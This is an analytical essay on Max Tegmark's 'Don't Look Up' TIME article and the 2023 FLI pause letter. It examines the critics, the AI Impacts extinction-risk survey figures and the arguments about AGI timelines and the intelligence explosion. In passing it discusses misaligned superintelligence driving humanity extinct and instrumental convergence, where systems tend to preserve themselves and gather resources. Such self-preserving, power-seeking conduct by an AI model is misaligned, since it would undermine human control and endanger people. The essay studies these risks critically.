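# Max Tegmark's "Don't Look Up" Essay on AI Risk and the 2023 Pause Letter

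## The pause letter, its critics and Tegmark's reply

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tries to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale harm, released an open letter asking AI labs to stop training their most powerful models for at least six months. No pause followed, and many commentators attacked the letter. On 25 April the institute's president, Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published an opinion essay in TIME titled *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (Tegmark, 2023). The essay compared the public response to AI with the denial of an approaching comet in the satirical film *Don't Look Up*, then answered, one by one, thirteen common ways of dismissing the idea that AI could cause human extinction.

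Tegmark uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean AI that can learn and carry out most of the intellectual tasks people can, including AI research. Superintelligence is "general intelligence far beyond human level", and he expects it to follow AGI quickly because an AGI could do the research that produces its own successor. Alignment is the work of making a system's goals fit human ones, and a misaligned system has goals that conflict with what people want. Tegmark's central claim is that a misaligned superintelligence could drive humanity extinct without malice, simply by being good at pursuing some other goal, and that nobody yet has a trustworthy plan for aligning one.

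### The letter and its signatories

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March, about a week after OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, released its language model GPT-4. It was a response to the commercial race that ChatGPT had set off. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had announced that "a race starts today" when the company launched a chatbot version of its search engine Bing. The institute described AI labs as "locked in an out-of-control race" to build digital minds that not even their creators could understand or reliably control. It also wrote that current systems were "becoming human-competitive at general tasks", citing two papers about GPT-4. OpenAI had written that independent review before training might become important "at some point", and the institute replied, "That point is now."

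The pause letter called on all labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 immediately, publicly and verifiably, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange a pause quickly. During the pause, labs and outside experts would write shared safety protocols, subject to independent audit, that would make any complying system "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research could continue. The letter's recommendations for policymakers included new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic content, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

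The institute's reasons were much broader. It asked whether machines should flood information channels with propaganda or take over all the jobs, whether people should build nonhuman minds that might replace them, and whether to risk losing control of civilisation. Neither "superintelligence" nor "extinction" occurs in the body of the letter. A reader could sign it out of worry about fake news alone, and some people signed for roughly that reason.

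Staff at the institute wrote the letter after consulting AI experts, including Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. Both signed it, as did Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the economist Daron Acemoglu and a few researchers at Google's AI lab DeepMind. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories at the launch, and the institute had counted 27,565 by 5 May.

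Some of the early signatures on the letter were fake. Gorrell, who covered the launch for the outlet Pirate Wires, found the names of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Bill Gates near the top of an early version. The institute's Anthony Aguirre told him that both signatures were fake and that staff had removed them. Altman's name then reappeared, along with the rapper Ja Rule's, before the institute stopped displaying new signatures so that its checks could catch up. The institute blamed people who had shared the letter on social media before its planned release. The fake signatures were embarrassing, but the institute had verified the leading names directly, and the letter's argument did not depend on the forged ones.

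### Objections in the first weeks

A more serious complaint came from researchers whose work the institute had cited. The letter's first footnote lists twelve works as evidence that advanced AI poses "profound risks". The first is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. Its title refers to their view that a language model strings together likely words without understanding them. Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) published the four researchers' joint response, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They wrote that the harms of AI "are real and present" and come from the people and corporations that deploy it, so regulators should focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that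 cited their research* quoted them dismissing "imaginary 'powerful digital minds'" as the wrong thing to worry about. They also objected that the letter came from a longtermist organisation, meaning one that gives great weight to humanity's survival and growth in the very distant future.

In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell added that it was unclear what would count as more powerful than GPT-4, and that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, whose work the letter also cited, had argued that existing AI could worsen dangers such as climate change and nuclear war. She told Reuters that AI did not need human-level intelligence to do so.

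Tegmark told Reuters that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously. He defended the footnote by saying, "If we cite someone, it just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence." This is a reasonable rule for citation, but it does not help him much here, because the sentence is about "AI systems with human-competitive intelligence". Bender denied that AI systems at the time had such intelligence, and Dori-Hacohen argued that the danger did not require it. A weaker sentence would have fitted their work better. Another cited researcher, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety in California, stood by the letter and thought it sensible to consider unlikely events with devastating consequences.

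Bender called the letter "dripping with #AIHype", and the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan developed that charge in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, published in AI Snake Oil. They agreed that misinformation, labour and safety were the right areas of concern, but argued that in each the institute had chosen a speculative danger over a present one. For instance, the letter warned of deliberate propaganda, while they thought the more immediate problem was people trusting AI output that was plausible but wrong. The news site CNET had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial articles and later found mistakes in 41 of them. Kapoor and Narayanan called the letter "criti-hype", meaning criticism that helps AI companies by advertising the power of their technology.

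They also thought containment was the wrong approach. A compressed version of LLaMA, Meta's language model, already ran on a 2020 laptop, with abilities in the same class as the older GPT-3, and nobody could recall it. That is a good argument against trying to contain models already in circulation. It applies less to the letter, which was aimed at the next and largest training runs. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz drew this distinction in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*. He saw almost no hope of controlling what people did with something like LLaMA, but thought the training of very large models was the most promising place to intervene because it is slow and expensive and takes specialised equipment.

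Other critics doubted that a pause could work, or opposed one even if it could. David Meyer (2023) collected several of them in *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call*, for Fortune. The investor Daniel Petre asked whether anyone really thought China or Russia would stop if the American companies did, and the Center for Data Innovation, an industry-friendly think tank, wanted the United States to speed up. The institute replied that six months was too short for anybody to catch up. The computer scientist Andrew Ng called the moratorium "a terrible idea" because only governments could enforce it, and they would be halting technologies they did not understand. According to Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023), Altman thought the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". He had a point, as did Mitchell, because the letter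 contains no measure of how powerful a model is. The Future of Life Institute supplied one only afterwards, in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), which suggested a cap on the total computation in a training run.

### Supporters with reservations

Many people who backed the letter did not much like it either. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist known for his scepticism about language models, signed and promoted it but conceded in *The Open Letter Controversy* that it was imperfect and "hypey". He did not think such models were close to AGI. Whereas Tegmark feared superintelligence, Marcus worried that companies were deploying unreliable systems very quickly with hardly any regulation, which could damage society even without superintelligence. He complained that most critics had offered no alternative, and he considered doing nothing the most foolish option.

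Mowshowitz takes extinction risk seriously, and he regretted that the institute had mixed it with propaganda and job losses, which call for quite different remedies. He expected the six-month pause to have very little direct effect, because labs could keep gathering data and improving their methods, then train a somewhat better model afterward. He saw the pause's value as practice at coordination, which the labs would need later for something more important.

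Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, checked how common such reservations were. The two MIT students sent 143 emails to early signatories and received 37 contributions, including 21 interviews. Almost none of the respondents had expected a pause when they signed. A large majority did not share the apocalyptic parts of the letter, and Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Respondents had signed to give companies an excuse for caution, or to get the attention of regulators and the public. The sample was small and self-selected, as the students acknowledged. Even so, the responses suggest that the letter's 27,565 signatures should not all be read as support for Tegmark's view of extinction.

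### The film and the essay

Tegmark's essay is narrower than the letter and argues for that view directly. It borrows from *Don't Look Up*, Adam McKay's satire about climate change, which Netflix released in December 2021. In the film, two astronomers discover a comet (Tegmark makes it an asteroid) that will hit the Earth in about six months and end human life. The president weighs the news against her electoral prospects, and a television show gives more attention to a pop star's love life. The government eventually launches a workable mission to deflect the comet, but calls it back because a technology billionaire with influence over the president wants to break the comet up and harvest its minerals. His scheme fails and the comet strikes. "Don't look up" is the slogan the president's supporters use once anyone can see the comet in the sky.

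Tegmark opens with a supposition: astronomers have found a large asteroid on its way, and half of them give it at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. He then cites a survey in which, as he reports it, half of AI researchers gave AI the same odds. One would expect a crash programme to steer AI somewhere safer, he writes, and the most influential responses have instead been "denial, mockery, and resignation". The rest of the essay is a catalogue of those responses, each under an asteroid heading:

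1. "There is no asteroid": only brains can reach human-level intelligence. Tegmark replies that intelligence is information processing, in carbon or in silicon.
2. "It won't hit us for a long time": AGI is decades off. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had just cut his estimate to 20 years or less.
3. "Mentioning the asteroid distracts from more pressing problems": talk of extinction crowds out bias, surveillance and lost jobs. Tegmark wants more attention to all of them.
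4. "The asteroid will stop before hitting us": progress will level off at AGI. He cites the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued that machines able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion".
5. "The asteroid will almost stop": language models cannot improve themselves quickly. An AGI could look for better designs, he answers.
6. "We'll be fine even if the asteroid hits us": a smarter machine will be kind, or will lack goals of its own. Humans wiped out the West African black rhino without hating it.
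7. "We've already taken all necessary precautions": the industry can regulate itself. It has taught AI to code, connected it to the internet, opened it to outside programmers and started a race.
8. "Don't deflect the asteroid, because it's valuable": superintelligence would bring enormous benefits. It would if it were aligned, he grants.
9. "Let's make the asteroid hit the U.S. first": a pause would help China. He thinks the race has no human winner.
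10. "Don't talk about the asteroid": companies fear regulation and researchers fear for their funding, so both keep quiet.
11. "We deserve getting hit by an asteroid": humanity has earned its end. People who believe so may not decide for everybody else.
12. "Asteroids are the natural next stage of cosmic life": AI is our worthy descendant. It would probably have nothing like human consciousness or compassion.
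13. "It's inevitable, so let's not try to avoid it": nobody can stop it. Not trying guarantees failure.

Tegmark closes his last answer by warning that humanity is racing toward a cliff. He says there is still time to slow down and turn, but people must first agree that the cliff exists. The essay ends with "Just look up!", which is also the title of the song that the film's pop stars perform to rally the public.

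The pause letter comes up in only two of these passages. Under the seventh heading, Tegmark notes that neither Altman nor DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, has agreed to a pause, and that no player can pause alone. Under the ninth, he explains that the six months are for putting safety standards and plans in place. He mentions the GPT-4 threshold in passing, without defending it, and says nothing about the footnotes or the signatures. He defends the case for a pause but hardly defends the letter's text, which many people had spent April criticising.

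TIME had already published a far more drastic piece on 29 March, Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, thought the letter was a step in the right direction but refused to sign it because it asked for too little. He argued that making superhuman AI safe could take thirty years or more, and that a failed first attempt would leave nobody alive to try again. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries, and for states to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

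Tegmark links to Yudkowsky's essay as one of the rare exceptions to the media's silence about superintelligence, but he does not adopt its proposals. An early reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *Max Tegmark's new Time article*, found Tegmark's essay "more palatable" and good to send to newcomers. In April 2023 Tegmark described the first step as "starting a broad conversation". The institute has since moved somewhat closer to Yudkowsky's position, calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

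## The asteroid comparison and the survey behind it

Tegmark's opening supposition is an argument from consistency. If experts give AI the same 10% chance of ending humanity as an asteroid, anyone who would back an emergency effort against the asteroid should explain why they don't back one against AI. Tegmark cites the survey figure twice, the second time against people who want superintelligence for its benefits. He stood by the comparison that September, calling the film "an excellent representation of where we are right now" in TIME's *Max Tegmark*. His critics mostly attacked the survey, although the comparison itself has the deeper problems.

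### Where the 10% comes from

The figure comes from the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* by AI Impacts, a small research group in Berkeley, California. The group took a random half of the researchers who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences (another survey team had the other half). It emailed those whose addresses it could find, about 4,271 people. Of these, 738 replied in the summer of 2022, some only in part, for a response rate of 17%.

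Three of the questions touched on extinction. The oldest, from a 2016 round, went to all respondents. They had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The median respondent put 5% on the worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Nearly half (48%) put at least 10% on it, and a quarter put 0%.

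"Extremely bad" is vague, so Katja Grace, who led the survey, added two questions with more explicit wording and gave each to a random subset of respondents. In the first, 149 people estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and their median answer was 5%. In the second, 162 people estimated the chance that human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and their median answer was 10%.

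A consistent person could not give both medians, because losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could end in disaster. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, called the result weird and attributed it to chance, since different people had answered the two questions and the middle of the distribution was close to the boundary between 5% and 10%. Another possible explanation is that people find a detailed story more believable than a bare one. Tegmark's "half" fits the control question and roughly fits the oldest one, but it does not fit the general question, which is the closest of the three to what he wrote.

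He also left out the disempowerment, in which people could lose all say over their future and still be alive. Grace counts the ambiguity between extinction and disempowerment among the survey's most serious limitations. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which she published in October 2025, she wrote that nobody knows how much of the probability respondents meant for literal extinction, and that there is some evidence it was a small part. The three questions also had no deadline, whereas an asteroid has a predicted impact date.

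### The right denominator

In May 2023 the Swedish writer Mathias Sundin published *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, which called the claim a factoid and mentioned Tegmark's essay. Sundin divided the 162 answers by the 4,271 people contacted and got a response rate of 4%. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (not the Margaret Mitchell of the *Stochastic Parrots* paper) found that only 81 people had given an answer of 10% or more. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, quoted that count in Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*. She thought it "quite a stretch" to present 81 people as half of all AI researchers, and she asked TIME to correct the essay. The online version still contains the claim.

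Grace replies that AI Impacts had far more questions than anyone would be willing to answer, so it showed most of them to a random fraction of respondents. Most of the people who did not answer an extinction question had never seen it. A random subset represents all the respondents, but with more noise.

She is right about this. Only 738 of the 4,271 people contacted replied, so the respondents could differ a lot from the field. The share who gave at least 10% should be calculated from the 162 people who answered that question. Half of them, 81, gave at least 10%, with a random error of about eight percentage points either way. Sundin's 4% counts people who never saw the question as if they had refused to answer it. Mitchell's 81 is accurate but leaves out the oldest question, where about 270 of the 559 people who answered gave the worst outcome at least a 10% chance.

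Grace wrote her fullest defence about the 2023 round, and only part of it applies to 2022. The point about random assignment still applies. AI Impacts gave people who had taken an earlier survey their old questions again, but the earlier surveys had also assigned those at random. Her argument about dropout applies less well. She argues that people quitting partway cannot have biased the results much, because 95% of those who started in 2023 finished. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), put the 2022 figure at 73%. Some of the rest may have quit because they found the questions silly. In the worst case, where nobody who missed the oldest question would have given 10%, the share falls from 48% to 36%. That would weaken the claim of "half", but more than a third of the respondents would still be seriously worried.

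### Who answers such a survey

The larger uncertainty is about the 83% who never replied. Researchers who worry about extinction may be more likely to answer a survey about the future of AI. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano estimated that if worried researchers were three times as likely to respond, 40% of respondents would represent only about 20% of the field. By the same arithmetic, the half that Tegmark cites would fall to a quarter.

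Grace doubts that the bias is anywhere near that large. As she had explained in *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023), AI Impacts usually offered money for taking part, and its invitations did not mention risk. In the 2023 round, only about a tenth of respondents had a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Her best evidence is that people who had barely thought about the subject gave the same median as everyone else, 5%. This is good support for the 5% median she defends, but it does not show that half of the field would say 10%.

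Weiss-Blatt also objected to the survey's funding. AI Impacts' funders included several organisations that worry about AI catastrophe and, at one time, Tegmark's Future of Life Institute. Grace answers that money for this kind of work is easy to find, so she has little reason to please funders, and that much of it is spent on paying respondents to reduce bias. The anonymised data are public, and Weiss-Blatt used them for her own analysis. Still, Tegmark should have told TIME's readers that his institute had supported the group whose figure he was quoting.

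In October 2023 AI Impacts repeated the survey on a larger scale, writing to about 20,000 authors from six publication venues. This time 2,778 took part, or 15%.

| Question | 2022 answers | 2022 median | 2023 answers | Gave at least 10% in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome | 559 | 5% | 2,704 | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI | 149 | 5% | 1,321 | 47% |
| The same, from failure to control AI | 162 | 10% | 661 | 51% |
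| The same as the second, within 100 years | not asked | – | 655 | 41% |

On the oldest question, the share of respondents giving at least 10% had fallen by ten percentage points in a year, and the average answer had dropped from 14% to 9%. Answers to the control question, which fits Tegmark's claim best, hardly changed. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published both rounds in October 2025, which addresses Weiss-Blatt's complaint that the 2022 survey had never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, and at the end of October 2025 Grace still described its results as "coming soon".

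The larger survey still drew criticism. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quoted Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, who had read the questions and declined to take part. He disliked being told to assume that machines will surpass people at every task. The oldest question does include that assumption, but the explicit extinction questions do not, and their shares were higher. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it because the questions included no mechanism by which AI would kill everyone. Margaret Mitchell pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the main AI ethics conferences.

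Dietterich's more damaging point was that most respondents probably did no careful risk analysis. Grace and her co-authors largely agree. The respondents are experts on AI, not forecasting, and their answers shift with the wording of the question. Superforecasters, people with a strong forecasting record, tend to give much lower estimates. In a 2022 exercise that Grace and colleagues cite, the median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, compared with 3% for the median AI expert.

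To be accurate, Tegmark would have had to write that about half of the machine-learning researchers who answered one survey question gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. That wording is clumsier and less frightening, but his argument does not depend on the difference, because even a 5% or 1% chance of an asteroid ending humanity would be alarming. The argument fails only if AI differs from an asteroid in some way that matters.

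### Measured odds and guessed odds

The response to a real asteroid in early 2025 tested part of the comparison. Astronomers discovered 2024 YR4, a rock roughly 60 metres across, in late December 2024 and soon found that it might hit the Earth in December 2032. It was big enough to wreck a city but far too small to threaten humanity. Even so, odds of just over 1% were enough for the International Asteroid Warning Network to issue a formal notice in January. NASA's estimate rose to 3.1% on 18 February and fell below 0.01% about a week later.

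The odds rose and then collapsed because each new observation narrowed the range of places where the asteroid could be in 2032. After a few weeks of observations, that range was still wide and included the Earth. As it shrank, the Earth filled a larger share of it, and the odds went up. Then the range shrank until it no longer included the Earth, and the odds fell to almost nothing. Astronomers in different agencies worked from the same observations and got similar numbers, and anyone who doubted them could observe the asteroid again.

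This episode supports Tegmark on one point, since people do respond to small odds of a disaster much less bad than extinction. It also shows a weakness in his comparison, because no instrument measures the path of AI and the estimates have not converged. In the 2022 survey, a quarter of respondents gave the worst outcome no chance, while 9% gave it at least even odds. More evidence may not settle the matter soon. In one forecasting exercise, worried and sceptical participants looked for questions whose answers by 2030 would bring their views closer together. They expected one of the best questions they found to close about 5% of the gap.

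A second difference is that the odds for AI depend partly on what people decide to build, whereas 2024 YR4 was on a fixed course. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), AI experts estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. The median was 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. A single number like Tegmark's 10% combines beliefs about the technology with beliefs about how fast companies will go and how well governments will respond.

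The survey figure therefore cannot be treated as an impact probability. It is good evidence that many people who know the technology are uneasy about where it leads, but weak evidence of how large the danger is. This does not make the risk small, and it arguably makes waiting a worse idea, because astronomers could expect a few more weeks of observation to sharpen their answer, while AI researchers have no equivalent.

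### Builders, benefits and the missing plan

AI researchers are building the thing they worry about, and most of them expect it to do good, whereas nobody builds asteroids or, outside the film, expects to profit from being hit by one. In the 2023 survey, 68% of researchers thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. They also disagreed about whether faster progress would be better, which astronomers would not do about a dangerous asteroid. When AI Impacts asked what rate of AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose slower progress and 39% chose faster.

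*Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complained about a similar mismatch, calling the concern that machine-learning researchers showed in public "wildly out of step" with the survey. A commenter on the post doubted that the stated probabilities were considered judgments. The researchers may also have meant their answers and thought the benefits worth the risk. Tegmark would say that the film covers this case, since the billionaire wants the comet for its minerals. But the billionaire's scheme is a fantasy, whereas AI is already useful and the same research produces both the benefits and the danger. Someone who opposes a pause for that reason has to weigh a loss of benefits that has no counterpart in the asteroid case.

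The film's scientists also have a plan, which Tegmark admits alignment researchers lack. That had changed little by September 2026, when Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic put the odds of extinction within a decade above 10% and said the company still had no plan for controlling superintelligence. If deflecting the asteroid means solving alignment, no solution is ready to use, and a crash programme would be funding basic research that might fail.

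Tegmark could reply, though he does not spell this out, that people can deflect the AI asteroid by not building it, which takes no new science and is not an option with a real asteroid. On this reading, AI is the easier threat to stop, at least physically, and the obstacle, as in the film, is getting people to agree when some of them stand to gain. This improves the comparison but makes it an argument for restraint until somebody has a plan, which could take far longer than the six months Tegmark was defending. It also requires everyone to hold back at once.

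### Disagreement and denial

Tegmark's harshest word for his opponents is "denial". The word is fair in the film, where the deniers reject something that astronomers have measured and that anyone can eventually see in the sky. A researcher who answers 0% in a survey is instead rejecting a forecast. That may be mistaken, even careless, but calling it denial assumes that the risk is real, which is the point in dispute.

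Tegmark offers reasons to distrust the sceptics. Most AI researchers get money from large technology companies, directly or indirectly, and people find it hard to picture exponential change or to fear what they have never experienced. These are plausible sources of error, though a motive for believing something does not make it false. They also apply to people who warn about AI, who have their own funders and reputations to protect.

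Two 2025 studies looked at what the sides disagree about. For the first, a researcher emailed 1,090 people who work in AI or AI safety, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and asked which arguments persuaded them, what they objected to and which safety concepts they knew. The 111 who took part fell into two broad camps, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and one that saw it as an agent they might not be able to control. Even so, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would all tend to preserve themselves and gather resources. Tegmark relies on this idea to explain why a superintelligence could be dangerous without malice.

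The least concerned people in that survey were also the least familiar with such concepts. This gives Tegmark some support, because it suggests that some of the scepticism comes from people who have never encountered the argument. But it is only a correlation in a small sample with a response rate of about 10%. The causation could also run the other way, because people who find the subject implausible have little reason to read about it.

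In December 2025, Nghi Truong, Phanish Puranam and Özgecan Koçak published an analysis of conversations about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast. They used language models to break the speakers' arguments into premises about definitions, facts, causes and morals. On extinction, they found no significant disagreement about moral values. The speakers disagreed mainly about a causal premise, whether designers can determine how a complex system will behave or whether important behaviour emerges that nobody planned. Podcast guests are not a representative sample, but the result is similar to the division between tool and agent in the other survey.

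If these findings are right, most of the people Tegmark is arguing with want the same outcome as he does but disagree with him about how controllable such systems are. Evidence can bear on that disagreement, even if slowly. Some of the responses he catalogues, such as refusing to discuss the subject at all, do deserve the harsher word, but many researchers hold a more mixed view. In the 2023 survey, 55% of those asked thought that people's concerns about AI risk came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research, yet the median respondent gave AI a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

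## The claims that superintelligence will not come or will do no harm

Since the survey does not measure the danger, Tegmark's case depends on his arguments about the technology. He makes most of them in answering six of the thirteen dismissals. Four of the six are doubts that superintelligence will arrive, at least soon. Events since 2023 are highly relevant to those four, but barely relevant to the idea that superintelligence would be a worthy successor to humanity.

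### Impossible in principle

Tegmark dismisses the belief that only brains can reach human-level intelligence as "carbon chauvinism", because he thinks intelligence is information processing, regardless of the material that does it. He invites people who hold this belief to predict publicly which tasks AI will never manage.

This is a philosophical position that some people reject, though Tegmark presents it as an insight from AI research. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, traces it to the 1955 proposal that gave the field its name, in which John McCarthy and his colleagues conjectured that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence. Bender argues that they avoided supporting the claim or defining its terms by calling it a conjecture, and then carried on as if learning and intelligence were computable.

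She is right that nobody has proved the conjecture, but Tegmark's argument doesn't need most of it. He is worried about what machines can do, and a system that could plan and design better than people would be dangerous whether or not it deserved to be called "intelligent". On that narrower question, the evidence since 2023 strongly favors him. AI has solved major open problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. The pseudonymous LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, guesses that the model responsible was OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra or a close relative. A chauvinist in 2023 might well have said that AI would never do such mathematics. Some barrier may still exist, but it has become hard to say where.

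### Decades away

In 2016 Andrew Ng compared worrying about AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Tegmark counters with Hinton's new estimate that AGI is 20 years away or less, possibly five, a Microsoft paper reporting "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4, and Bengio's view that GPT-4 basically passes the Turing test. Forecasters on a prediction market expected superintelligence to follow AGI in less than a year. Tegmark concludes that superintelligence is a nearer concern than climate change or most people's retirement.

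The obvious reply is that experts have been wrong about this before, and that an expert's change of mind is not a measurement. I. J. Good, whose argument Tegmark relies on, thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Boys Who Cried AI's *I. J. Good* lists this forecast as a failure.

There are better measurements now. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. It used to estimate that this length doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons* reported that by early 2026 the more recent models pointed to a doubling about every three and a half months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. The research group Epoch AI also found an acceleration around the arrival of "reasoning" models, which work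 through a problem at length before answering, but not on all four of its measures. On a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, progress stayed linear, perhaps because companies had not trained their models for such conditions.

Cal Newport, a computer scientist and author, writes in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026) that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence, or whether one is possible, and that it is "many, many key technical innovations away". He thinks making language models bigger will not be nearly enough. A reader replied that in early 2026 the best models had scored no more than 2% on ARC-AGI-3, a difficult reasoning benchmark, and had solved it by September. Another reader answered that benchmarks are closer to knowledge checks than to measures of raw intelligence.

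Kapoor and Narayanan, who had attacked the pause letter in 2023, offer a more precise version of that doubt. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), they and Rishi Bommasani argue that AI has advanced fastest on tasks where success is easy to verify, and describe a "growing chasm" between those tasks and open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research and write it up, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. The results in mathematics fit this pattern, because a proof is unusually easy to check. But Tegmark's definition of AGI covers most intellectual work, which is generally harder to check than a proof.

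This is a good reason to doubt that AGI has arrived, but not to think it is decades away. Kapoor and colleagues do not claim that it is; they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and plan to repeat their test. It is too early to judge Hinton's forecast of 2028 to 2043, but Ng's comparison with Mars now looks plainly wrong.

### From AGI to superintelligence

Tegmark's answer to people who expect progress to stall at AGI is a passage from Good, a statistician who had been a wartime codebreaker. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, argued roughly as follows:

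1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can. If people designed it, that includes machines better than itself.
4. Its successors could do the same, which would produce an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind.

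The first three steps are hard to fault. The fourth also requires that the gains not shrink too fast. Suppose the first redesign makes a machine 10% better and each later one adds half the previous percentage. The machines keep improving forever, but they never get more than about 21% better than the original. Good's claim that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow was therefore too strong.

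When Tegmark quotes Good's definition, he adds "what we now call AGI" in brackets after "ultraintelligent machine". This is a mistake by the essay's own definitions. AGI can do most of the intellectual tasks that people can, while Good's machine far surpasses everybody at all of them, which is much closer to superintelligence. Good's argument therefore starts from the machine whose arrival Tegmark is trying to establish. It might explain why superintelligence would keep improving, but it cannot show that AGI leads to superintelligence.

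The gap can probably be filled, because AGI as Tegmark defines it can do AI research. A company that had one could run many copies day and night, which would be like hiring an enormous number of capable researchers. How quickly they reached superintelligence would depend on whether a shortage of researchers is what slows AI progress.

Tegmark thinks it could happen very fast. As people drop out of the loop, he writes, the time technology takes to double could shrink from years to weeks or hours. Physics limits a clump of matter to at most about a quadrillion quintillion (10<sup>33</sup>) times more computing than the state of the art in 2023. Reaching that limit takes about 110 doublings, since 2<sup>110</sup> is about 1.3 × 10<sup>33</sup>. This would take 110 years at one doubling a year, a little over two years at one a week, and less than five days at one an hour.

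All three timetables end at the same physical limit. The limit determines how much improvement is possible but not how fast it will happen, so we cannot use it to decide which timetable is right. Someone who expects one doubling a year can accept all of Tegmark's physics and still not expect an explosion.

The speed depends on the slowest part of the work. Suppose a doubling takes a year, with researchers spending nine months thinking and writing code and three months waiting for experiments. If AI did the thinking and coding instantly, each doubling would still take three months, and 110 of them would take more than 27 years. Chips could also be a bottleneck, because somebody has to manufacture and install them. The easiest improvements may also come first, leaving harder ones for later rounds.

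More computing does not necessarily bring more ability, either. Eight months before Tegmark's essay, Grace (2022), who ran the survey he cites, argued in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that some tasks may leave little room to improve on human performance. She noted that nobody can beat a competent player at tic-tac-toe, and that chaos may keep even a brilliant forecaster from predicting the weather much further ahead. She guessed that many important tasks have a lot of room above human level, but considered the question open.

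### Language models and self-improvement

People who work on AI often raise a narrower objection with Tegmark, that large language models are unlikely to improve themselves rapidly. He replies that Good never assumed the machine would keep the same design. Humanity came to process more information by inventing printing, universities and computers, without growing larger brains. Tegmark argues that better designs must exist because Einstein's brain outperformed GPT-4 at physics while learning from far less data and using only 12 watts. He says that once people have AGI, some will tell it to find those designs, as people had already asked GPT-4 to build self-improving AI.

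Einstein's brain shows that a more efficient learner is possible, but not that one is easy to find, and evolution had a very long time to work on brains. Recent progress has come more from better data than from better model designs. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) paired published model recipes from each year from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from each of those years, and trained small models on the combinations. Better data had cut the computing needed for a given performance 12-fold, and better models only 3.7-fold. These were small experiments, and AI can help to improve data too, but they suggest that Tegmark's search for a brilliant new architecture is only one possible route to progress.

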